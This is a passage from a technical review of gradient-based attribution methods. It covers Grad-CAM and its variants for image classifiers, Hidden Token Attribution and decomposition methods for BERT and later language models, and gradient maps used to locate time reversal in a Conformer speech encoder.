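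Multiplying by the activations also makes Grad-CAM depend on each channel's zero point. Suppose we add 3 to one channel at every position and subtract it again in the next layer. The network's outputs and all the derivatives stay the same, so the influence map does too. But Grad-CAM's weighted sum gains $3\alpha_k$ at every position before the ReLU, which can make cells positive that the ReLU would otherwise have set to zero.

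### The class score is a convention

Grad-CAM can start from any quantity that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to the log-probability of a caption and to answers to questions about images. When the question was what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" highlighted its red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Eshghi and colleagues add that Grad-CAM can start from a detector's box, the similarity between an image and a text, or a feature vector.

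For segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, one variant restricts the gradient to a chosen region of the output. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) notes that the papers behind this variant and a later refinement checked their maps only by eye. Evidence that the maps are reliable for one target, such as a class score, does not automatically carry over to another, such as a region of the output.

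### The original evidence

The original tests used classifiers that are now very old. In the main localisation test, the researchers kept the parts of each map above 15 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. For VGG-16, the error was 56.51 per cent with Grad-CAM and 61.12 per cent with plain gradients of the class score. (The ablation tests above had a higher base error because they used one crop of each image instead of ten.) VGG-16 mislabelled 30.38 per cent of the images, and these count as errors for both methods. Among the correctly labelled images, the box was wrong for about 38 per cent with Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with plain gradients.

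In a second test, 43 people judged which of two objects in a photograph a map depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels but lets only positive gradients through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. The study shows that Grad-CAM makes a pixel map more specific to a class, but it did not test Grad-CAM alone. Guessing would have been right half of the time, so even the better result is modest.

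The most direct test of whether the maps reflect what the network computes compared them with the effect of covering patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Later work hasn't settled how faithful the maps are, partly because they are so coarse. *NObSP* (2026) compared several methods of this family on a pixel-level measure of faithfulness, but all of them scored near zero, so it used a region-based measure instead.

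Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to using localisation scores as evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and gets a poor score for missing the train. This seems right, and an example from Selvaraju and colleagues supports it. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM map was useful because it highlighted faces and hairstyles rather than the white coat or the stethoscope. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

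### The objection to averaging gradients

Draelos and Carin's main criticism is that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use. For example, suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, both with an activation of 3. The final linear layer multiplies the first position by 2 and the second by 0, so the score of 6 comes entirely from the first position. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a value of 3.

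Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

$$H_p = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}\, A^k_p$$

In the example, this gives (6, 0). When a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the derivatives are that layer's weights, so the values of $H_p$ add up to the score minus the bias. Channels can still cancel within a position, but they cancel in the same way when the network computes the score. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

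The strongest independent evidence comes from Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a version of VGG-16 in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, have no effect on any score. To do this, they fixed at zero all the weights that connect the lowest nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows to the classifier. The network still labelled 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent without the restriction.

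They then made images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible strip. On average, the L2 norm of the Grad-CAM map within the strip was about 22 per cent of the norm of the whole map. An evenly bright map would score 49 per cent, but the correct value is zero, which HiResCAM scored exactly. The same paper proves that the problem can arise without any training. If a simple network has random weights, more than 20 filters and an output that does not depend on the lower half of the image, the expected Grad-CAM value is still positive wherever the image is not black, including in that half.

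The objection matters more for some networks than for others. Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNets and DenseNets do. The maps also match if several layers follow the pooling, because the score still depends on each channel only through its average. This probably explains why *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found very similar maps for the classifier MobileNetV2. The paper attributes the similarity to the small 7×7 grid, but MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, which would make the maps identical at any grid size.

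HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers and no pooling, or to earlier layers. Draelos and Carin's numerical comparison adds little to their proof, since it measures the distance from a "ground truth" that equals the HiResCAM map by definition. Grad-CAM was slightly better at outlining objects. In their ResNet-34 variant, the average overlap with the true outline was 31.8 per cent for Grad-CAM and 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. People who compared the maps found Grad-CAM's larger for most classes. Larger maps are useful for a rough outline, but they are not evidence that Grad-CAM shows what the network used.

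*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) repeats this criticism, arguing that the average discards information about where in each channel the relevant activity lies, and that this information "is not noise".

### The enlargement problem

HiResCAM put nothing in the invisible strip, but it also blanked much of the visible image. The lowest nine rows of the layer have no effect on the score, so the enlarged map is zero over 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent is invisible. The five upper rows depend on pixels well below their own positions in the grid, so changing those pixels can alter the score. HiResCAM's map is correct for the layer, but enlarging it to cover the image wrongly assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels at its own position.

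Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, some of whom later devised the dead pixel test, measured how far the cells reach. For the last feature map of VGG-16, the average effective receptive field was close to a Gaussian, with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. They replace interpolation with a sum in which every cell spreads its value over the image in this shape:

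$$L(x,y) = \sum_p L_p \exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_p)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{(y-y_p)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]$$

Here $(x_p, y_p)$ is the position of cell $p$ in the image. Ordinary interpolation limits a cell's effect to the area within the centres of the neighbouring cells, 16 pixels away, whereas with the Gaussian the cell horizontally still contributes 88 per cent of its peak value at that distance and 13 per cent four cells away.

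To test the maps, they dimmed each image according to its map and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. The average drop was 46.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 21.9 per cent with the new method. This comparison favours the new method because its maps are wider and so hide less of the image. When every map kept exactly half of the pixels, the drops were closer, at 47.9 and 39.9 per cent. The new method also leaves out the gradient averaging and the ReLU, so the Gaussian alone may not account for the improvement. A narrower Gaussian of 20 pixels gave maps much like Grad-CAM's, which suggests that averaging the gradients has a smoothing effect.

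The Gaussian has the right width on average, but its shape is the same for every cell and every image. Measured fields change with the image's content, as they did in GLIC. Backpropagating from a cell to the pixels would measure that cell's field directly, but it would require at least one backward pass per cell.

### Positive gradients and norms

Grad-CAM++, a popular variant from 2018, replaces the average gradient with a weighted sum of positive gradients:

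$$w_k = \sum_p a^k_p\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}\Big)$$

The coefficients $a^k_p$ are supposed to measure the importance of each position, and their formula uses second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found a mistake in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. In practice, the coefficients hardly matter, because they were nearly always close to 1/2 over 10,000 images, and rescaling the map removes any constant factor. A few reached the hundreds of thousands because the formula's denominator can be close to zero.

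The remaining step sets negative derivatives to zero before averaging. A channel with derivatives of 3 and −3 at two positions gets a weight of 0 in Grad-CAM and 1.5 with positive gradients. No channel can have a negative weight, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU has no effect in a layer that follows a ReLU. This should produce broader maps, and in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test Grad-CAM++ did put more in the invisible strip, about 29 per cent compared with 22 for Grad-CAM.

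Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, keep the magnitude instead. If $g_p$ is the list of derivatives at position $p$ and $A_p$ the list of activations there, their map is

$$m_p = \lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert A_p\rVert$$

The formula comes from imagining a layer inserted at this point that multiplies the features at each position by the same weight matrix. The gradient of the training loss with respect to those weights is a sum over positions, and $m_p$ is the size of position $p$'s term, so the map shows which positions would change the weights most. If both methods start from the same score, the HiResCAM value is the same product of norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $g_p$ and $A_p$. NormGrad drops the cosine, and so the sign, which means that in a photograph of a cat and a dog it highlights both animals whichever one the user asks about.

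In *There and Back Again* (2020), the same group compared several reductions in the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest point lies within 15 pixels of the named object. These are the results on 4,952 photographs, with the best single layer for each method:

| Map at the hidden layer | Reduction over channels | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Signed sum | 80.0% | 76.8% |
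| Gradient | Largest absolute value | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Gradient times activation (HiResCAM's formula) | Signed sum | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Signed sum, positive part | 90.3% | 86.6% |
| NormGrad | Product of norms | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| NormGrad, positive products only | Norm | 87.4% | 86.0% |

For the bare gradient, the signed sum did worst in both networks. Cancellation is a likely cause, although taking the largest value instead of adding may explain part of the gap. When the gradient is multiplied by the activation, the signed sum does better than the norm. Its sign then distinguishes evidence for the named object from evidence against it, which helps in finding that object.

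### Grad-CAM at earlier layers

Averaging the gradients over positions hurts Grad-CAM most at earlier layers. At most layers of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored below the 69.6 per cent achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to each channel having the same weight at every position. An early channel that responds to fur is active on both a cat and a dog, and separating them takes derivatives that vary by position instead of a single weight.

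Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026), in *Combi-CAM*, seem to find the opposite. They applied Grad-CAM to all 32 blocks of an EfficientNet-B4 that estimates where a photograph was taken. In an aerial view of Paris, the Eiffel Tower stood out from block 22 onwards, counting from zero, and was more distinct there than in the final block. But this is still late in the network, since blocks 22 to 29 of the standard EfficientNet-B4 have the same coarse grid as the last two. The authors also infer from the higher peak values that these blocks contribute more to the decision than the last one does. This doesn't follow, since a map with one sharp peak can have a higher maximum than a broad map with a larger total.

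Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to early layers of networks without classes. Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, used it on a network that predicts the friction of blood against the wall of a brain aneurysm from a 36×36 grid of blood speeds. The output is another 36×36 grid, so they used the sum of its values as the Grad-CAM target. They made maps at four stages of the network's encoder, the part that shrinks the grid, from 18×18 positions at the first stage to 2×2 at the last.

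The first-stage map was brightest where the speed changed sharply, especially in the lower right quarter. Two other methods, which replace quarters of the input with zeros, also ranked that quarter as the most important. This is decent evidence that the quarter as a whole matters, but it doesn't support the fine detail within it. Grad-CAM gives each feature the same weight at every position, so the detail comes from the features, and early convolutional features often respond to edges regardless of the task. Because the target is a sum, a feature that raises the friction at one part of the wall and lowers it equally at another gets no weight.

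## BERT: how much of each word reaches each layer

Grad-CAM treats each position in a hidden layer as representing the part of the input at the same place. This assumption may not hold in a language model, where every position can draw on the whole text from the first layer onwards. In 2019, Brunner and colleagues tested it on BERT, a language model from Google, by backpropagating from every position in every layer to every input token. They called the method Hidden Token Attribution.

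### What attention weights leave out

BERT was trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask token and to predict whether one sentence follows another. Its input starts with a classification token, CLS, whose final features are used to classify the whole text. A separator token, SEP, follows each sentence. Brunner and colleagues studied a version with 12 layers, each with 768 features at every position.

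The positions exchange information only through self-attention. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes a weight $a_{ji}$ for every pair of positions. The weights are positive, and those that position $j$ gives to all positions add up to 1. If $h_i$ is the list of features at position $i$ and $W$ is a matrix the head has learned, the head's output at position $j$ is

$$o_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\, W h_i$$

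The layer combines the 12 outputs and adds the result to the features already at position $j$ (a skip connection, or residual connection). It then applies layer normalisation and runs a small feed-forward network at each position separately.

After the first layer, $h_i$ is already a mixture of several words, so the attention weight $a_{ji}$ does not measure how much word $i$ contributes to word $j$. It also does not account for the size of $W h_i$ or how much of the old $h_j$ the residual connection preserves.

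Each head outputs only 64 numbers per position, so in a passage of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, a well-known peak of attention on the separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared.

### Shares of a gradient norm

Hidden Token Attribution goes back to the input instead. Let $x_i$ be the input embedding of token $i$ and $h^l_j$ the features at position $j$ after layer $l$. The share of token $i$ in that hidden embedding is

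$$c^l_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h^l_j / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h^l_j / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

Brunner and colleagues chose the L2 norm to measure the absolute size of each token's contribution, since a hidden embedding has no right answer that a token could support or oppose. For a decision such as "positive review", they recommend the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which keeps the sign of the contribution.

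Multiplying the gradient by the input also changes what is measured, from the effect of a small change to the effect of the token at its actual size. The difference can be small. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) ranked tokens by the gradient of BERT's output and deleted the top ones. On single sentences from film reviews, the predicted class's probability fell by an average of 0.204 when tokens were ranked by the L2 norm of the gradient, and 0.199 when they were ranked by the norm of gradient times input.

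### The norm of a matrix

The derivative of one hidden embedding with respect to one input embedding is a 768 by 768 matrix, and the formula does not specify how to take its norm. One option is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This needs one backward pass per feature of the hidden embedding, or about 200 million for the 21,723 tokens and 12 layers of the main experiment. The other option is to add up the hidden embedding's 768 features, backpropagate once from the sum and take the norm of the resulting vector, which needs about 260,000 passes.

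Brunner and colleagues' paper links to Google's code for BERT but not to code for the attribution itself, and there seems to be no public release that would settle which version they used. Google's code runs on TensorFlow, whose basic gradient function, `tf.gradients`, adds up all the outputs before differentiating, so the summed version would have been easier to write. However, the computation required does not rule out the full matrix. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) computed a variant with an explicit Frobenius norm, one layer at a time, for 256 sentences in about two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

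The choice matters a great deal in BERT because every layer ends in layer normalisation. If the features are summed before the backward pass, each feature is weighted by how far its gain differs from the average gain, as in the three-input network. Modarressi and colleagues found that BERT's layer normalisations have a few outlier gains, more than three standard deviations from the mean. If Brunner and colleagues summed first, the few features with those gains would have had far more weight in the published shares than the rest of the embedding.

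*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, does not resolve this. They applied the formula to single attention heads, from the features entering a head to the head's output, and compared the shares with the attention weights. The correlation was above 0.85 for 90 per cent of the heads, which they take as validating the method.

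But a high correlation is close to guaranteed. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of $o_j$ with respect to $h_i$ is $a_{ji}W$. Its Frobenius norm is $a_{ji}$ times the norm of $W$, so dividing by the total gives a share of exactly $a_{ji}$. Summing the features first gives the same share, because it only replaces $W$ with the sum of its rows. The test therefore confirms that the gradients were computed sensibly, but its result would be much the same with either norm. It also avoids the problem with layer normalisation, because a head's output has not yet been normalised.

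### A tenth of the final embedding

The main experiment used the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), in which each of 408 examples is a pair of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing. They contain 53 tokens on average. For each hidden embedding, Brunner and colleagues recorded the share of the token at the same position, and whether any other token had a larger one:

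| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, more than two thirds of the measured sensitivity is to other tokens. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep larger shares than determiners and prepositions, and the difference becomes clear from the fourth layer.

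The context is mostly local. At every depth, the nearest neighbours have the largest shares on average, though the shares of tokens more than ten places away grow in the later layers. Self-attention doesn't require this locality, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT learned to work locally, much as the vision transformer DeiT-S did. They aligned the maps by distance from the starting token before averaging over all positions, so the result does not depend on a central position.

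The CLS token is an exception. It draws mainly on the tokens around the first separator, where one sentence ends and the next begins, and most of all on the two tokens on either side of the separator. This makes sense because BERT's second training task uses the CLS token to decide whether the two sentences belong together.

Individual words show plausible patterns too. In a sentence about a business that "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy", the embedding of "fit" depends on neighbouring words in the early layers. Towards the last layers, it depends on the verb's object, "strategy", and on the word "fit" in the second sentence. These examples come from one randomly picked sentence pair, so they illustrate the method more than they establish anything about BERT.

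Pascual and colleagues' comparison of attention with gradients shows more clearly how attention alone can mislead. BERT's heads attend mostly to earlier tokens in the early layers and mostly to later tokens in the later layers. But when they backpropagated to the input, Pascual and colleagues found that the heads after layer 4 drew on both sides much more evenly than their attention weights suggest, because the later tokens these heads attend to have already absorbed information from the left.

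### What dividing by the total hides

Dividing by the total discards the overall size of the gradients, so a position with gradient norms of 3 and 1 gets the same shares as one with norms of 300 and 100.

The same loss affects comparisons between layers. If a token's own norm is 3 and the others total 7, its share is 30 per cent. If its own norm stays at 3 while the others grow to 18, its share falls to about 14 per cent. The published medians fall by about this much between layers 1 and 6, which could equally mean that a word's influence shrinks, stays constant or grows more slowly than its context's influence. The unnormalised norms would distinguish these cases.

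A token's share also depends on passage length, because every additional token adds to the total. Tokens kept somewhat larger shares of their own embeddings on CoLA, a dataset of sentences averaging 11 tokens, than on MRPC, and Brunner and colleagues attribute this to the shorter sentences. In a passage of 53 tokens, a share of 10.7 per cent leaves an average of 1.7 per cent for each of the others, so the position's own token still has about six times the influence of a typical other token.

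### Why a word with a small share can be recovered

In the same paper, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden embeddings back to input embeddings. They then matched each mapped embedding to the input token in the same passage whose embedding was closest in angle. For the last layer, this identified the right token 93 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for random guessing. A word can therefore usually be identified from its final embedding, even though it seems to make up only a tenth of it.

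Part of the explanation is that the test measures only which token is closest. In a simplified case, a hidden embedding is a weighted sum of 53 input embeddings of equal length, all at right angles to one another. If the position's own token has weight 0.107 and each of the others about 0.017, the gradient shares are 10.7 and 1.7 per cent. The cosine similarity between this sum and the position's own token is about 0.65, compared with about 0.10 for every other token, so the closest match is always the position's own token.

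This does not cover the 30 per cent of positions where another token has the largest share, since the test fails for only 7 per cent. But a trained map can do more than compare. The gradient norm depends on the scale of each feature, and a linear map can undo that scale. Suppose a hidden embedding has two features, the first equal to a number from token A and the second equal to ten times a number from token B. A's share is then 9 per cent and B's is 91 per cent, but a map that uses only the first feature still recovers A's number exactly.

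A model can also infer a word from its neighbours, as BERT does for masked tokens. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained transformers of the same design on different tasks and estimated how much information each position holds about its own input token. In the model trained to fill in masked tokens, this information fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model rebuilds the token's identity from the context. A word recovered in this way can have little influence on the embedding it is recovered from. In Brunner and colleagues' experiment, the recovery rate declined with depth and did not rise again, so rebuilding may play a smaller part in BERT, or the test may be too easy to show it.

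*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different token sequences different hidden representations. In principle, the input can therefore be recovered from these representations even if a token's share of the influence is tiny, as long as the numbers are precise enough.

The distinction affects Grad-CAM on text. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) score positions at a hidden layer of models like BERT by multiplying each position's own gradient by its activation, which is HiResCAM's formula. They note that after one transformer block a position no longer corresponds to a single token, so a score at position 5 does not belong to the fifth word. To pass the scores back to words, they apply the part of the model that predicts masked tokens to each hidden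 embedding and use the predicted probabilities of the passage's own tokens as weights. These weights show which words the embedding resembles. Gradient shares are better suited to tracing where its features came from, but they need many more backward passes.

### Masking a token, or splitting the sum

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sorts input attribution methods into those that use gradients, those that perturb the input, and those that track how layers mix context. The last two kinds can also measure how much of a word reaches a hidden layer.

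The simplest perturbation is to replace one token with the mask token, run the model again and measure how far each hidden embedding moves. For a passage of 53 tokens, 54 forward passes cover every token, layer and position, whereas computing the full gradient matrices would take nearly 490,000 backward passes. Masking also measures the effect of replacing a whole token, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to its embedding. However, the result includes BERT's reaction to the mask token itself, which BERT was trained to treat as a missing word to predict. If a word occurs in both sentences of a pair, masking one copy may change little because the other remains.

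Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, splits sums instead. An attention layer adds up vectors, so its output at position $j$ is a sum of one vector $T_{ji}$ for each input $i$, plus a constant:

$$y_j = \sum_i T_{ji} + \text{constant}$$

The vector $T_{ji}$ contains everything that the heads bring from position $i$, and $T_{jj}$ also includes the residual connection. Layer normalisation fits into this scheme if its divisor stays fixed at the value it took for the passage. The split comes from earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured each contribution by the length of its vector. Ferrando and colleagues instead measure how close it comes to the whole output:

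$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y_j \rVert_1 - \lVert y_j - T_{ji} \rVert_1\big)$$

They divide these scores by their total, then multiply the tables for successive layers to trace contributions back to the input. An example with three tokens shows how the two measures differ. The vectors add up to $y = (4, 2)$:

| Token | Its vector | L1 norm | ALTI score before division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 6 | 6 |
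| B | (3, −3) | 6 | 0 |
| C | (−3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

Measured by vector length, each token contributes a third. ALTI attributes the whole output to A because B and C cancel. This describes the output's composition well, but the output still depends on B, since removing B alone would move it to (1, 5).

In deletion tests on six combinations of model and dataset, removing the tokens that ALTI ranked highest always lowered the predicted probability more than removing those the gradient methods ranked highest. For BERT on the film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.317, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method. This is strong evidence that ALTI finds the tokens a prediction depends on, but weaker evidence about how hidden layers mix tokens, because the gradients started from the output score and the tests did not include Hidden Token Attribution. ALTI skips the feed-forward networks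 and the final classifier, so its map is the same for every class.

Decomposition and gradient methods seem to give different estimates of how much mixing occurs. According to Modarressi and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's layers mostly preserve each token and mix in little from the others, whereas Hidden Token Attribution shows context dominating after one layer. Much of the difference may come from how the context is totalled. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the context vectors and take the length of the sum, while Brunner and colleagues take a norm for each token and add up the norms. For the imaginary embedding with 53 inputs at right angles, the 52 context vectors have a combined length of about 0.124, compared with 0.107 for the position's own token. Context then makes up 54 per cent of the total by the first method and 89 per cent by the second.

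The two approaches can rank tokens quite similarly. Modarressi and colleagues combined the decomposed layers of BERT models trained for three classification tasks and compared the result with gradient times input for the class score. The rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.78. Raw attention weights, combined across the layers in the same way, gave correlations of −0.11, −0.06 and 0.12. Computing the gradients for 256 sentences took two hours, while all the decomposition and attention methods together took five seconds for the same sentences.

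Newer methods express activations as exact sums of contributions from the input tokens, through the whole network. *DePass* (2025) splits each hidden state into one component per input token and carries these components forward. At any layer, the components add up to the hidden state, and their effects on a predicted token's score add up to that score. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) obtains a matrix whose rows, multiplied by the input embeddings, give the activations of the last layer. This is related to gradient times input, but for hidden features. Both methods show what an activation is made of, but not how that mixture would change if a word changed, because a different word would also alter the attention weights.

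### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on larger models usually starts the backward pass at the output, because a full matrix for every hidden position is too costly. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, come closest to Brunner and colleagues' formula. Let $J_{ts}$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the output scores at position $t$ with respect to input token $s$. The influence of the token is

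$$\frac{\sum_{t} \lVert J_{ts} \rVert_F}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{t} \lVert J_{ts'} \rVert_F}$$

Maiorca and colleagues specify the Frobenius norm. They sum over the output positions before dividing, so more sensitive positions count for more, whereas Brunner and colleagues' shares give every position equal weight. To keep the computation manageable, they use a random estimator on a random subset of the matrices.

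They compared this influence with attention in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 85 documents. They averaged the attention each token receives over all heads and positions, weighting it by the size of each head's output from that token. With the average effect of position removed, the rank correlation with influence was 0.635, or 0.534 without the weighting. So attention weights can be a fair guide to influence when pooled over a whole model, even though single weights are not. One reason is that the heads' contributions cancel very little. In four trained models, the norm of their sum was at most 17 per cent below what it would be if the contributions were at right angles to each other.

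Influence also seems to depend on the text as much as on the model. Maiorca and colleagues found that the influence profiles of Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention, matched the pooled attention of transformers about as well as a transformer's own influence profile did.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) averages gradient norms for the predicted next token over many texts. The resulting profiles are often U-shaped, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the text. Attention weights multiplied through the layers match these profiles poorly, and in one model they collapse onto the first token. Adding a residual connection whose strength varies by layer improved the match in all 30 comparisons. This fits the evidence from BERT that the residual connection carries much of each token forward.

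Liu and colleagues gave a LLaMA model number sequences to continue and used the gradient of the final hidden vector's length to measure each token's influence. For a chaotic series with recurring patterns, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values. For a random walk, which has no patterns to reuse, they were mostly near the end. This suggests that the model continues a chaotic series by finding a similar earlier stretch and copying what followed it.

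*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) starts from a signal that is harder to defend. It measures how strongly distant tokens affect predictions by adding up the scores of all words in the vocabulary, averaging over the last 20 positions and taking the gradient norm at each input token. But raising every score equally changes this sum without changing the softmax probabilities. Conversely, if a distant token raises the score of "Paris" by 1 and lowers that of "London" by 1, the prediction changes while the sum stays the same. The measured decay with distance may still be roughly right if the effect on every combination of scores fades at a similar rate. Repeating the measurement with a few random combinations would be enough to test this.

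## A speech encoder that reversed time

Even in BERT's last layer, most positions still depend more on their own token than on any other, but self-attention does not guarantee this. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024) describe speech recognisers whose hidden layers reverse the whole recording in time. They used gradients at successive layers to find where the reversal happened.

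### From sound to text

The recogniser receives audio frames spaced 10 milliseconds apart. A small convolutional network merges them into frames of 60 milliseconds, so a four-second recording becomes about 67 positions. Twelve Conformer blocks then process these frames. Each block contains self-attention, a convolution and two feed-forward networks. The convolutional network and the 12 blocks together form the encoder.

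A second network, the decoder, writes the text one label at a time. Each label is a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of about 1,000. For each label, the decoder computes attention weights over the encoder's output frames (cross-attention) and uses them to average those frames. If every frame has kept its place, the weights shift from earlier to later frames as the text proceeds.

In the faulty models, cross-attention moved from right to left. For the sentence "Dearest Catherine, beware how you give your heart", the decoder attended near the end of the encoder's output for "Dearest" and near the beginning for "heart". The encoder must therefore have swapped the two ends of the recording, but the cross-attention weights do not show which block did it.

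### One gradient per label

Let $h^i_t$ be the features of frame $t$ after block $i$, with $i = 0$ for the frames entering the first block, and let $y_s$ be the correct label at place $s$ in the text. For each label and frame, Schmitt and colleagues computed

$$G^i_{s,t} = \log \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p(y_s \mid y_1, \dots, y_{s-1}, x)}{\partial h^i_t} \right\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the recording. The L2 norm runs over the feature dimensions of a frame, and the logarithm makes weak gradients visible in a plot without changing their ranking. Each layer gets a grid with one row per label and one column per frame.

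Like Grad-CAM, this calculation starts at the output and stops at a hidden layer. But it has a separate target for every label, and it does not use the activations or set negative values to zero. It also keeps the frames separate, whereas Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions.

That last choice was essential here. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also computes gradients from the correct label to hidden layers, in networks that recognise speech sounds from magnetic recordings of the brain. It averages the absolute gradients over a layer's entire output to get one number per layer. That number can show which speech sounds the layer is most sensitive to, but it would be the same if the frames were in reverse order.

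Starting from a log-probability also affects how bright each row is. If $z_k$ is the decoder's score for label $k$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h}$$

When the decoder is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the two terms nearly cancel. A label that the decoder can guess from the preceding text may therefore have a dim row at every frame. Early in training, the rows for "you" and the end-of-text marker were brighter than the others throughout. Schmitt and colleagues infer that the encoder matters more for those labels, but the decoder may just have been less sure of them.

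A layer influence map would instead go from the frames of a hidden layer back to the audio. It would need no transcript but many more backward passes. The example sentence has 15 labels, including the end marker. Each backward pass from a label goes through every block, so 15 passes produce the grids for all the layers. Mapping each of the 67 frames at each of the 12 blocks back to the audio would take at least 804 passes.

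### Two diagonals at block 9

At the output of block 9, the grid showed two crossing lines of strong gradients, one in the original order and one in the reversed order. At the output of block 10, only the reversed line remained, so the reversal took place inside that block.

The reversed line at block 9 could easily suggest that the recording was already partly reversed there. A toy version with three frames shows why it wasn't. Let $u_1, u_2, u_3$ be the frames leaving block 9, still in their original order and each holding one word. Block 10 adds three times the mirrored frame to each frame:

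$$v_1 = 3u_3 + u_1, \qquad v_2 = 3u_2 + u_2, \qquad v_3 = 3u_1 + u_3$$

The decoder finds the first word in $v_3$, the second in $v_2$ and the third in $v_1$. The gradient sizes are:

| Label | At the output of block 10 | At the output of block 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First word | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Second word | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Third word | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |

At block 9, the first word's gradient is 3 at frame 1, which holds that word, and 1 at frame 3, which holds the third word. Frame 3 affects the first word only because block 10 adds it to the position from which the decoder reads that word. Schmitt and colleagues likewise attribute the second line at block 9 to the residual connection inside the next block.

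Gradients from the layer back to the input would show the crossing one block later. In the toy version, $v_3$ depends on $u_1$ with a weight of 3 and on $u_3$ with a weight of 1, so the frames of block 10 would produce both lines, while the frames of block 9 would produce only the original one. Either method would identify block 10, but a researcher who confused the two directions would attribute the reversal to the wrong block.

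### What became of the original order

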